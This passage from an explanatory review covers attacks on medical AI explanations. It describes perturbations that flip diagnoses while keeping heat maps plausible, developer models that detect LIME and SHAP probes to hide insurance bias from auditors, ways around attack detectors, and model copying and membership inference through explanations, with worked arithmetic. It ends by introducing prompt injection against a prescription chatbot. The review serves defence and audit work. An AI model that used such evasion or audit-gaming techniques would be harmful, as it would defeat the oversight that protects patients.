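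Ordinary attacks on such signals tend to spoil the explanation. A good explanation of an ECG usually highlights a short stretch, such as the sharp spike when the main chambers of the heart contract (the QRS complex). But an attack such as PGD, the standard method described earlier, makes tiny changes along the whole trace, and each altered point can pick up a little importance. Wang's team proved, under certain assumptions about the explanation method, that after one step of such an attack the expected importance outside the highlighted stretch is at least:

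c × ε × (d − |Ω|)

Here d is the number of values in the signal, |Ω| is the number in the highlighted stretch, and c is a constant. In a one-second ECG with 360 values, the spike might cover about 36. The other 324 would each gain a little importance, and the highlight would blur across the trace.

The team's attack avoids this by searching for short stretches of the signal that affect both the diagnosis and the explanation. It then adjusts the frequencies within those stretches, which changes the signal smoothly instead of adding scattered changes along it. The attacker needs full access to both the classifier and the explanation method.

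The researchers tested the attack on six sets of data with three explanation methods. These are some of the results for one of the methods, TimeX++:

| Data | What happened to the signal | Changed to the attacker's chosen answer | Match with the reference region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (LowVar) | Random noise | 1.4% | 0.786 |
| | PGD | 84.6% | 0.258 |
| | New attack | 84.8% | 0.845 |
| ECG | Random noise | 9.3% | 0.636 |
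| | PGD | 94.6% | 0.639 |
| | New attack | 95.1% | 0.713 |
| Epilepsy (brain waves) | PGD | 19.1% | 0.658 |
| | New attack | 19.9% | 0.912 |

The last column shows how well the highlighted points match a reference region, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the synthetic and ECG data, that region is the part of the signal that determines the right answer. The epilepsy data have no such annotation, so the reference is the top 10% of points in the model's explanation of the original signal.

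On the synthetic data, PGD and the new attack succeeded about equally often, but the explanations under PGD mostly pointed to the wrong place, while those under the new attack pointed to the right one. The explanations under the new attack also matched the reference better (0.845) than explanations of signals with random noise (0.786), although noise almost never changed the answer. The new attack optimises the explanation to look right, which random noise does not do.

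The ECG data consist of 92,511 heartbeats from 47 real patients. The model had to classify each heartbeat as normal or as one of two conduction faults, left or right bundle branch block. The new attack's advantage over PGD was much smaller here, at 0.713 against 0.639. But PGD already hardly disturbed the explanations, since its score was nearly the same as for random noise. An auditor who checked whether the model focused on the QRS complex would have had little chance of spotting even PGD, which changed about 95% of the diagnoses.

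The epilepsy result tests more directly whether the model's own explanation survives. The match was close, at 0.912, but only one diagnosis in five changed.

The attacks could also change each value by up to 10% of the signal's full range, compared with less than 1% in the tests by Repetto and colleagues. On an ECG that spans 1.5 millivolts, this allows shifts of up to 150 microvolts, about 15 times the size that Jia and Liao considered too small to notice. A cardiologist looking at the trace might see that something was wrong.

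### What this means for audits

A hospital could monitor an AI's explanations, trusting a prediction while its explanation stays consistent with a reference and investigating when the explanation changes. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker can evade this monitoring, and the imaging tests show that it would also raise false alarms.

Suppose a hospital uses a plain gradient map to explain chest X-ray diagnoses and investigates whenever the map's structural similarity falls below 0.5. This alarm would go off for the average film under the explanation-only attack, which scores 0.31, but also for the average compressed film, which scores 0.33. A threshold below 0.31 would let both through. An attack that changed the diagnosis but preserved the map would not trigger the alarm at any threshold.

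To compute these similarity scores for the alarm, the hospital would also need the heat map of the original, unaltered film. If it still had a trusted copy of that film, it could compare the two files directly and would not need the heat map.

Without a trusted copy, an auditor could check whether the explanation is typical of the diagnosis, for example whether a diagnosis of bundle branch block rests on the QRS complex. The attack on ECGs was designed to pass this check. For the same reason, a log full of normal-looking heat maps is weak evidence that nobody tampered with the diagnoses, though an auditor might use the log to spot a clumsy attack that scattered the highlights of many patients at once.

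### Attacks with less access, tested outside medicine

Both of these attacks require detailed knowledge of the model, which an outsider may not have. Two other groups tested attacks meant to require less knowledge, but they used everyday photographs, so their results only suggest what may be possible in medicine.

In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) needed access only to the model's predictions and explanations to carry out their attack. To disrupt the explanation for a photograph of a dog, they found the class the model considered second most likely, such as a cat, and faintly blended in the pixels that mattered most in a clear picture of a cat. The model still classified the photograph as a dog, but the added pixels disrupted its explanation. In medicine, an attacker might blend traces of a clear case of pneumonia into an X-ray that shows a mass.

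The attack's effectiveness depended on the network. With the faintest blend and a tenth of the cat's important pixels, the explanation from a vision transformer changed by 72%, compared with 32% for random noise. On an older convolutional network, ResNet-18, the figures were 38% and 35%, so the attack was barely better than noise. Each network's confidence changed by only about one percentage point.

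In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with text. CLIP's heat map shows which patches of an image best fit a word. The attack makes some patches fit a different word while the image as a whole keeps its label. In one example, the model still recognised a bench, but the highlight moved to the background. The paper opens with a hypothetical chest X-ray that the model correctly diagnoses as pneumonia while the heat map moves to an irrelevant area.

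In Babadi and Karimipour's tests, most of the patches highlighted in CLIP's explanations stayed the same after the attack, although they conclude that attackers can manipulate these explanations arbitrarily. They compared the most strongly highlighted patches before and after the attack, and measured overlap as the number of patches in both maps divided by the number in either. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the overlap was 0.45 to 0.55, so roughly 60% to 70% of the highlighted patches stayed the same. On another collection, Flickr30k, the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87.

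One of their checks also contradicts their interpretation. When they removed the part of the attack meant to move the highlight, the overlap fell from 0.79 to 0.72, so by their own measure the highlight moved more without it. They describe the attack as grey-box, but it uses the model's derivatives. These are easy to obtain for CLIP because its parameters are public, but hard to obtain for a commercial diagnostic system whose parameters are secret.

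### When the developer falsifies the explanation

The developer has more power over an explanation than any of these attackers. A developer can build the deception into the model, and so doesn't have to alter each patient's scan or stay within a perturbation budget. A developer might do this to hide a bias from regulators and hospitals.

Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, are vulnerable to attacks on their explanations. To explain a prediction for one patient, LIME and a common version of SHAP make many altered copies of the patient's record, run the model on them and see which changes affect the output. An outside auditor can do this without access to the model's internals. But the altered copies often contain combinations that no real patient would have, such as pregnancy at age 80.

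In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed how a developer can exploit these unrealistic copies. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, their method uses a model that discriminates when given realistic data but behaves differently on the artificial records that LIME and SHAP create. The explanations then describe the model's behaviour on those records.

A program that decides how urgently patients need a specialist might give lower priority to people without insurance. Its developer could hide this by adding a component that recognises artificial records, so that the program uses only symptoms and test results for those. An auditor who ran LIME on an uninsured patient's record would see breathing rate and blood oxygen ranked as the most important factors and insurance near the bottom. That ranking would accurately describe how the program treats the altered copies of the record that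 LIME generates, but the patient would still wait longer for lack of insurance.

Developers can falsify heat maps too. In 2019, Heo and colleagues retrained image classifiers to produce misleading heat maps while staying accurate.

Regulators read explanations too. The FDA has no test that would expose a false list from SHAP, and the AI Act's provisions against manipulation do not cover the developer. A notified body in the EU could object to a false explanation, but only if it discovered the deception.

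A regulator can detect the bias without relying on explanations. It could take the records of real uninsured patients, change only the insurance status and see whether the priority changes. The altered records would still look realistic, so the program could not easily detect the test. The regulator could also compare how long insured and uninsured patients with similar symptoms wait. Both checks require the regulator to run the software or obtain its results, and the FDA does neither before exempt software goes on sale.

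## Training against attacks, and what it did to explanations in radiology

Developers can make a model harder to fool by training it on altered images. This also tends to make its saliency maps clearer, although the training isn't designed to improve explanations. If the effect is real, protecting a diagnosis from manipulation also gives doctors a better explanation of it. The main medical evidence comes from *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021), a *Nature Communications* study in which six radiologists rated saliency maps.

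### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training repeats two steps. For each batch of training images, the developer searches for the perturbation that most increases the model's error within a perturbation budget. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error on the perturbed images, which keep their correct labels. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, the goal is to:

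minimise over θ the average of [max L(f(x + δ), y)], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, and the developer has to solve it again for every batch because the model keeps changing. Han and colleagues solved it with ten steps of PGD. Their budget let each pixel change by at most 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is slightly more than one of the 255 steps in a normal image.

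### Why the saliency maps become cleaner

When ε is small, the worst perturbation raises the error by about ε × Σ|∂L/∂xᵢ|. Training against it therefore works like a penalty on the total size of the slopes ∂L/∂xᵢ, and a plain saliency map displays those slopes.

Suppose one pixel is 0.5 brighter in diseased films than in healthy ones, while 1,000 other pixels are each 0.001 brighter on average. One linear model gives the first pixel a weight of 1, and another gives each of the other 1,000 a weight of 0.5. Both separate the two groups by 0.5 points. With an ε of 0.005, an attacker can move the first model's score by only 0.005 but the second model's by 2.5, five times the gap between the groups. Adversarial training favours the first model, whose map is a single bright spot.

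In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for two-layer networks. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training and assumes unlimited data and neurons and a perturbation budget that shrinks to zero. In experiments with deeper networks on everyday photographs, they found sparser maps even at budgets too small to reduce accuracy much. When they limited the perturbation's overall size instead of the change to each pixel, training did not make the maps sparser, which fits the theory.

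Ordinary medical models rely on scattered, faint patterns. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) altered training images so that a model misclassified them, then labelled each image with that wrong class. To a specialist, the images would look unchanged and the labels would be wrong. A new model trained only on these images still reached 59% accuracy on unaltered tissue slides (guessing would give 11%) and 82% on unaltered chest X-rays (guessing would give 50%), so the invisible patterns carried real diagnostic information.

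An ordinary model's noisy map may therefore be faithful, because the model does use patterns that look like noise. Adversarial training changes which patterns the model uses, and so changes the map.

### What six radiologists saw

Han and colleagues trained the same network design in three ways on 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 knee MRI slices and 6,691 patches from lung CT scans. They used ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with separate normalisation for clean and perturbed images.

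Normalisation layers rescale the numbers inside a network according to their average and spread in each batch. Perturbed images can have different averages and spreads from clean ones, and a single set of layers then can't fit both exactly. With a single set, about the first 65% of the network's layers carried nearly the same information, as if the network were shallower. The third model used one set of normalisation layers for clean images and another for perturbed ones, and used the same parameters for both everywhere else.

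The researchers made every map from the plain derivatives of the model's error. Six radiologists independently rated the maps for 100 images of each type, from 0 (no correlation between the highlights and the disease) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous one). These are the average ratings:

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
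| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement was large, but the best maps were still mediocre. Even the chest X-ray average fell between 2, which meant a "doubtful" moderate correlation, and 3, which meant a definite but partial one.

The team also tested whether training with random noise would have the same effect. One radiologist rated maps from models trained on randomly perturbed X-rays at 1.14 and 1.35, depending on the amount of noise, and maps from an adversarially trained model at 2.14. Searching for the worst perturbation therefore seems to matter.

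### Whether the better maps are more faithful

The radiologists judged whether the highlights matched the disease, which measures plausibility. They did not test the maps for faithfulness or make diagnoses with and without them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the maps' effect on diagnostic accuracy is an open question.

Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it applies here. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, cites work by Adebayo and colleagues showing that some saliency methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters.

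*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* measured both qualities, though on everyday images. The researchers tested faithfulness with an erasure test, removing each map's top-ranked pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell. They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate, from 1 to 5, how much each map made them trust the model.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
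|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 |
| Faithfulness, clothing images | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Faithfulness, small photographs | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy, clothing images | 89.9% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy, small photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% |

The students trusted the adversarially trained models much more, although these models were about ten points less accurate and their maps were about equally faithful. For another explanation method, Integrated Gradients, faithfulness on the photographs rose from 0.42 to 0.49. Adversarial training may make some maps more faithful, but people's ratings can rise far more than faithfulness.

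The effect on stability was also mixed. After adversarial training, the maps changed less when the researchers added random noise to an image, but they changed more relative to the change in the model's output. This may be partly because adversarial training makes the output change less, so any change in the map looks large by comparison.

The fracture study by Najafi and colleagues is more recent and also measured where the highlights fall. Orthopaedic surgeons marked the fractures on 69 X-rays. The brightest 15% of the most robust model's saliency map covered 63% of the marked points, compared with 26% for an ordinary network and about 15% expected from a random map. The models had different designs, however, so the training may explain only part of the gap. Coverage also did not always rise with robustness, since the fourth most robust of the six models covered more than the second and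 third.

### Accuracy on clean images

Earlier researchers had found that adversarial training makes models less accurate on unaltered images. Han and colleagues saw the same on their small MRI and CT collections when they used a single set of normalisation layers. The loss of accuracy was smaller on the large X-ray collection. With separate normalisation layers, they found no significant difference from ordinary training on any of the three collections.

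That result is weaker for the X-rays than it sounds, because the main test set contained only 202 of them and the team counted a difference as significant only at p < 0.001. In a more informative test on 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the model with separate normalisation came close to the ordinary one overall but did slightly worse on an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. In the main collection, it was also less accurate and less consistent on pneumonia, which appeared in only 2.4% of cases, so "plentiful data" has to mean many examples of each disease.

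The paper attributes the preserved accuracy to the normalisation layers for clean images and the robustness to the separate layers for perturbed ones. A hospital would therefore have to choose which layers to use for each film without knowing whether someone had altered it.

The 2026 results show a clearer loss of accuracy. In the tests by Mouton and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points across five kinds of medical image. Those images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so the loss on full-size scans could differ. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models adversarially trained on everyday images with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average loss was between 3.5 and 17.5 points, depending on the image collection and type of attack. Only two models beat their ordinary counterparts, by less than half a point.

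A hospital may still prefer the adversarially trained model if its scans vary in quality. When Mouton and colleagues tested both models on retinal scans with blur, noise, compression and similar faults, the ordinary model was 28% accurate and the adversarially trained one was 61% accurate. Adversarial training helped with such faults in four of the five image types, but not in chest X-rays.

Training against attacks also takes more computation. An ordinary training step runs each batch forwards and backwards through the network once. The method used by Han and colleagues needs roughly 12 such passes, ten to create the attack and two to train on the clean and perturbed images. This matters most for developers with large networks or 3D scans.

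### Which attacks the training covers

Adversarial training protects a model only against the kinds of change used in training. A model trained on shifts of one brightness step may fail against shifts of eight, and training on either size doesn't prepare it for a tumour drawn into a mammogram. The training must also be good at finding perturbations that fool the model. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that if the search often misses them, the model will not resist a stronger attack.

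Adversarial training gives only partial protection, even against attacks of the strength used in training. In the study by Mouton and colleagues, adversarially trained models kept 57% to 74% accuracy under attack at 4/255, while ordinary models fell to about zero. An attacker could still make the adversarially trained models get roughly one diagnosis in three wrong.

Models that use a few measurements may be easier to protect. Karikari attacked models that predict diabetes, heart disease and stroke, allowing only clinically plausible changes. Attacks on the diabetes model also changed which input its SHAP explanation ranked first. Adversarial training stopped every attack tested on all three models. Capping extreme input values, which takes less computation, failed completely when the attack on the diabetes model spread small changes over several inputs.

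### Unusual explanations as an alarm

Explanations might also help detect attacks that training does not stop. *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, by Watson and Al Moubayed at Durham University, describes detectors that look for unusual SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to the output. In their chest X-ray example, the important pixels formed clusters in the chest before an attack and were scattered across the image afterwards.

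Two of their detectors learned from the SHAP values of both genuine and attacked inputs. A third used a network trained to compress and rebuild SHAP values from genuine inputs only. Such a network rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly, so a large error suggests an attack. A small classifier, trained with attacked examples, flagged errors that were large enough to be suspicious.

The researchers tested the detectors on X-rays from a model that diagnoses an enlarged heart, and on health records from models that predict death in intensive care or high blood pressure. The table shows how often each detector was right:

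| Detector | X-rays, familiar attack | X-rays, new attack | Intensive-care records | Blood-pressure records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, trained on attacks | 100% | 55–65% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Simple network, trained on attacks | 99–100% | 46–58% | 77% | 81% |
| Rebuilding network | 85–88% | 86–88% | 66% | 53% |

The detectors trained on attacks were almost perfect on those attacks but less accurate when the attack changed. The rebuilding network handled a new attack on X-rays as well as a familiar one, which makes it more useful to a hospital that cannot predict the attack. But it did poorly on health records, where the attack alters few entries and disturbs the SHAP values less.

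A detector with 88% accuracy would also be difficult to use in a clinic. If its 12% error rate held for genuine films, a hospital that took 1,000 X-rays a day would have to investigate about 120 false alarms, and the detector wrongly flagged a higher proportion of films from patients with an enlarged heart than from those without.

Watson and Al Moubayed did not test an attack that keeps the SHAP values normal, leaving this important test for later work. The explanation-preserving attacks described earlier show that attackers can keep the explanations from other methods looking normal.

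### A detector that adds noise

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026), a radiology study from October, describes a detector that uses the model's predictions instead of its explanations. The detector adds random noise to an image and compares the predictions before and after. A little noise should barely affect the prediction for a genuine scan, but it can disrupt a carefully calculated perturbation and move the prediction back towards the original diagnosis. The detector repeats this eight times, takes the median and flags the scan if the prediction moves more than a set amount. It needs no extra training, so a hospital could add it to an existing model.

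The tests covered three networks and four kinds of attack, using chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. On average, the detector flagged 94.8% of the attacked images and 3.0% of the clean ones. If one film in 10,000 were altered, as in the mammography example, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms for each altered film.

The tests also favoured the detector. Each attack stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped, which left many images close to the model's threshold. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska note that noise has more effect on such images. They also discarded failed attacks. When they included them for one chest X-ray model, the detection rate fell to 86.1%, although missing a failed attack does little harm.

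### Whether an informed attacker could evade it

The paper concludes that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against the detector, meaning one designed with knowledge of how the defence works. It argues that noise destroys information, so an attack that survives noise is hard to make, but the researchers did not try to make one.

Suppose the detector flags any scan whose pneumonia score moves by more than 0.10 when noise is added. An ordinary attack lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.49, but noise raises it to 0.80, so the detector flags the scan. An informed attacker would instead look for a perturbation that keeps the score low in the noisy copies too. If the score were 0.05 before the noise and 0.09 after it, the detector would not flag the scan. Such a perturbation may be harder to find if the change to the scan must stay small, but Tramèr and colleagues explain that attackers can handle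 the randomness with a standard method, averaging the model's derivatives over many random draws.

A similar detector did badly once the attacker knew about it. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) compared predictions before and after removing noise from an image, and caught about 98% of ordinary attacks in one test on handwritten digits. When the researchers designed an attack to keep the two predictions the same, the attack failed on only about a third of the images.

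Other detectors have also failed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and broke all of them with attacks tailored to each. Attacks also succeeded without full knowledge of the system, so keeping its details secret did not protect it.

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), simple detectors identified attacks on medical images with an AUC above 0.98, because the attacks disturbed large areas outside the diseased region. But *Medical Aegis* (2021) reported that an attacker could imitate the internal features of clean medical images and completely bypass leading detectors.

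Some detectors have survived adaptive attacks by their own developers. The one in *Medical Aegis* kept an AUC above 0.90 against most attackers who knew all its parameters. *Attack as Defense* (2021) combined two detectors with adversarial training and cut the success of adaptive attacks on small photographs from 72% to zero. But developers may overlook ways to defeat their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 of the defences they studied, although the developers of almost all of them had already tested adaptive attacks.

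The claim about the October detector is therefore unsupported and probably wrong. The detector could still catch attackers who use standard tools and don't know about it. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska concede that the detector would be weaker against a visible patch added to a scan, but they expect a radiologist to notice one. A realistic tumour drawn into the image would be harder to catch, because the model should still detect it through a little noise and a radiologist may not recognise it as fake.

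## What an explanation reveals to an attacker

A person with access to a diagnostic system can use its explanations to copy the model or find out whose records it was trained on. The attacker can do this by entering patients' details like any other user and saving the answers, without breaking into the developer's servers.

### Copying a risk score with 20 inputs

Suppose a company sells a program that estimates a patient's risk of kidney failure from 20 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and potassium. It uses logistic regression, a simple model common in medicine. The program multiplies each measurement xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds a constant b, and turns the total s into a probability p:

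s = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The company keeps the 20 weights and the constant secret. But anyone who sees the exact probability p can calculate s = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the 21 unknowns, and answers for 21 suitably chosen patients are enough to find them all. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this attack.

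The attacker could enter one invented patient and then 20 variations, each with a different measurement raised by one unit. If the first patient's risk is 10%, s is -2.20. If an extra unit of potassium raises the risk to 20%, s becomes -1.39, so the weight for potassium is 0.81.

Now suppose the program also gives a gradient explanation, which lists how fast the risk changes with each measurement. For this model, the slope is:

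∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p)wᵢ

The attacker knows p, so they can divide each slope by p(1 − p) to get the weight. For a patient with a 20% risk, p(1 − p) is 0.16, and a slope of 0.13 for potassium again gives a weight of 0.81. One query yields all 20 weights, and the attacker can then calculate the constant from s. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives this calculation for a model with 784 inputs.

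A list of SHAP contributions is hardly safer for such a simple model. On the scale of s, potassium's contribution is usually computed as its weight times the gap between the patient's level and the average. An attacker can work out every weight from the contributions for two patients who differ in every measurement.

The explanation reduces the number of queries an attacker needs from 21 to one, but 21 is already a small number. Tramèr's team copied a diabetes model with nine queries and a breast cancer model with 11, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test case. Withholding explanations would not protect these models if they still showed exact probabilities. For many clinical risk scores, an attacker needs no queries because their developers published the weights.

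### Why deep networks are harder to copy

A logistic model uses the same weights for every patient, but a deep network's gradient changes from one image to the next, so each gradient describes the network only near one image.

Milli and colleagues worked out how to copy a network with a single hidden layer of h units. The change in slope between two neighbouring flat facets of the network's output surface gives the weights of one hidden unit, apart from their sign. The attacker searches along a line for these changes and then uses the network's outputs to settle the signs. Under certain assumptions, the number of queries grows roughly as h × log h, however many inputs the network has. Their proof does not cover deeper networks, so for those they trained a new model to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original:

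| Model | Images | Queries with gradients | Queries without |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network | Small photographs | 100 | 10,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 (larger networks) | Small photographs | About a tenth as many as without | – |

SmoothGrad gave the most stable heat maps for convolutional networks in the 2026 imaging tests, but it helped the attacker almost as much as plain gradients did. Making an explanation more stable therefore does not necessarily make it less useful to an attacker.

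Large networks can take far more queries if the attacker has no suitable images. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, Miura and colleagues generated their own images and needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81% accuracy on small photographs, compared with 20 million without gradients. A hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a day would need almost seven years to send 2.5 million queries. An attacker with automated access to a vendor's cloud service could send them much faster.

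### From a copied model to an altered diagnosis

An outsider with a copy of the model can do most of what a white-box attacker can. They can calculate derivatives, try thousands of perturbations on the copy, and send only the finished one to the real system, so the developer never sees the failed attempts.

The attacker's copy of the kidney score is exact. Suppose the program refers patients whose risk is at least 20%, and one patient's risk is 30%. The attacker can calculate that lowering the recorded potassium by about 0.7 units will bring the risk just below 20%. A copy of a deep network is only approximate, so an attack that works on the copy may fail on the original, as some did in the 2018 tests by Finlayson and colleagues.

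A copy can also expose personal data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with about 41,000 queries and used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in the original model's training data. They estimated that attacking the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries.

### Finding out who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. This can be harmful if the training data include only people with a particular disease, because membership then reveals the diagnosis. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that classifies types of cancer. Or suppose a clinic trained a model on its HIV patients to predict kidney problems from routine blood tests. An employer who had an applicant's blood results and found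 that the model was trained on them would know that the applicant had HIV. Membership reveals less if the training data cover everyone a hospital treated.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, used explanations that give the slope of the model's output with respect to each input. They measured how much the slopes varied across a record's inputs and guessed that records with little variation came from the training data. The attack works because models tend to be more certain about records they have memorised, and greater certainty makes the slopes smaller, so they vary less. In the logistic formula, the slopes are proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model is 50% certain and about 0.01, or 25 times smaller, when it is 99% certain.

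The attack worked on a model that predicted procedures from Texas hospital records. That model was 98% accurate on its training patients and 52% accurate on others, so it had memorised a great deal. The attack did no better than guessing on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, where accuracy was 64% on training patients and 61% on others. Combining the explanation with the model's predictions worked no better than using the stronger of the two alone. A gradient explanation therefore adds the most risk when the system otherwise shows only a diagnosis.

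Showing past cases is much riskier. Shokri and colleagues tested a method that explains a prediction by displaying the training records that most influenced it. They used the same diabetic data, with a logistic model trained on 2,000 patients. When they entered each training patient's record, that record was among the five displayed for 63% of patients. In these cases the attacker sees the record itself and doesn't have to guess. The figure was 100% for children under 10, whose records were unusual, although each training set had only about four such children. A system that looked for the most similar past patient could be even worse, since the closest match to a training record is the record itself.

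In the same study, attacks using LIME did no better than guessing, and the researchers conjectured that explanations of this type were safe. Hamdache and colleagues have since shown otherwise. LIME fits a simple linear model around the patient, from which an attacker can estimate how far the patient is from the point where the diagnosis would change:

distance = |e·x + b − 0.5| / ‖e‖

Here e is LIME's list of weights, ‖e‖ is its overall size, x is the patient's record in the scaled form LIME uses, and b is LIME's constant. For a counterfactual explanation, the attacker measures the distance between the patient's record and the altered version. The attacker can set a threshold using about 30 records they know to be in or out of the training data, and then needs one query per person. The attack succeeded up to 95% of the time. A hospital that contributed patients to a shared model would have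 some of the records needed to set the threshold.

There is little medical evidence. Oksuz and colleagues report that counterfactual explanations raised the success rate of one attack on brain-wave data from 58% to 77%, while several attacks on diabetes data did about as well as guessing. None of the attacks described here targeted a diagnostic product in clinical use, so nobody knows how much information such products leak.

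### What each kind of explanation discloses

An explanation can also reveal a patient's measurements. Someone who knows the kidney score's weights and averages and sees that potassium contributed 0.81 can calculate that the patient's potassium is one unit above average. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi proved that exact Shapley values allow perfect reconstruction of the inputs to a linear model. Doctors normally have those measurements already, so the danger arises when a hospital sends the explanation to someone who should not see the full record.

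| Explanation | What it discloses about the model | What it discloses about patients |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | General method, error rates and known weaknesses | Group statistics |
| Heat map | Important areas, and sometimes the slopes | Clues for reconstructing the image, if someone steals the map |
| List of contributions | Weights of a simple model, or which inputs to vary in a complex one | The explained patient's measurements, and sometimes membership |
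| Gradients | Weights of a simple model, or a shortcut to copying a complex one | Sometimes membership |
| Counterfactual | A point close to where the diagnosis changes | Sometimes membership |
| Similar past cases | Which cases shaped the output | Real patients' records |

Labelling gives away little because it is the same for every patient, so an attacker learns nothing more from it by querying repeatedly. Most of what the FDA recommends for exempt software is of this kind. A counterfactual saves the attacker from searching for the point where the diagnosis changes. Without one, an attacker can find that point by repeatedly halving the gap between two patients with different diagnoses, as *Cutpurse* (2026) does. With counterfactuals, Aïvodji and colleagues needed 1,000 queries to copy a model of census data closely enough to agree with it about 93% of the time.

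This ordering is only a rough guide. Oksuz and colleagues found no type of explanation that was always unsafe, because the risk depends on the model and what the attacker already knows. They also found little research on written explanations from language models, which may soon be the kind doctors see most.

### What protection costs the clinician

Rounding is the remedy that least affects doctors, who would rarely treat a risk of 20.4% differently from one of 20%. If the kidney program showed only whole percentages, an attacker could learn from the two answers of 10% and 20% only that the weight for potassium was between 0.73 and 0.90. The attacker could narrow that range with larger changes or more queries.

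Hiding the probability altogether is worse for the doctor, because a borderline result then looks the same as a near-certain one. It also protects the model only partly, since Tramèr's team could still make copies that agreed with the originals more than 99% of the time, although they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Developers can also make the explanation less detailed, for example by naming the three most important measurements without their weights. A doctor could still notice that one of them was out of date but couldn't tell how much it had affected the result.

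A limit of 100 patients a day would stop an attacker from sending millions of images, and few doctors would notice it. But the kidney score takes only 21 queries, and the attack by Hamdache and colleagues takes one per person once the threshold is set. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts. A stricter system could block a series of nearly identical patients, but a careful doctor might enter such a series to see whether a different potassium level would change the advice. Blocking it would remove one of the few ways doctors can test an explanation themselves.

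Restricting detailed explanations to authenticated clinicians adds little work for them if they already log in to the hospital's record system. This keeps out strangers but not dishonest staff or someone with a stolen password. Patients and independent researchers would also lose access, unless an authority examined the details privately, as EU law allows in disputes over trade secrets. Explanations that staff save or forward need the same protection as the patient's record.

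Adding noise makes explanations less exact, and the doctor may see different reasons for the same patient on different days. If the noise changes each time, an attacker can average it out by repeating the query. The results so far are mixed. Oksuz and colleagues report that the noise and other changes to explanations tested in *DeepLeak* (2026) reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. But in another study they reviewed, small changes to explanations lowered the accuracy of copied models by less than one percentage point.

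Developers can instead add noise during training, using a method called differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any one patient's record in the training data can affect the model. This does not stop attackers from copying the model or protect the patient whose result the system explains. Oksuz and colleagues cite tests in which it substantially damaged the model's accuracy and its explanations.

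For explanations that show similar past cases, a better solution is for the developer to use only cases from patients who agreed to be shown or from a published teaching collection. The matches would be less close, especially for rare diseases, but nobody could use them to find out who else was in the training data.

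## Language models misled by false instructions and false evidence: the Utah prescription assistant

An attacker can mislead a language model with ordinary sentences, without knowing its parameters or calculating derivatives. The attacker can plant instructions for the model to obey (prompt injection) or supply false evidence for it to reason from, such as an invented guideline or test result. In early 2026 a security firm used both methods on a chatbot made by Doctronic, a New York company whose AI had just begun renewing prescriptions in Utah.

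### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules to let a company test an AI product. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic and the state's licensing division, and Doctronic's prescription renewal service opened to patients in January 2026. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* describes this as the first time an AI system could legally take part in routine prescription renewals in the United States.

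The signed text still carries the title Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. It sets out how a renewal works:

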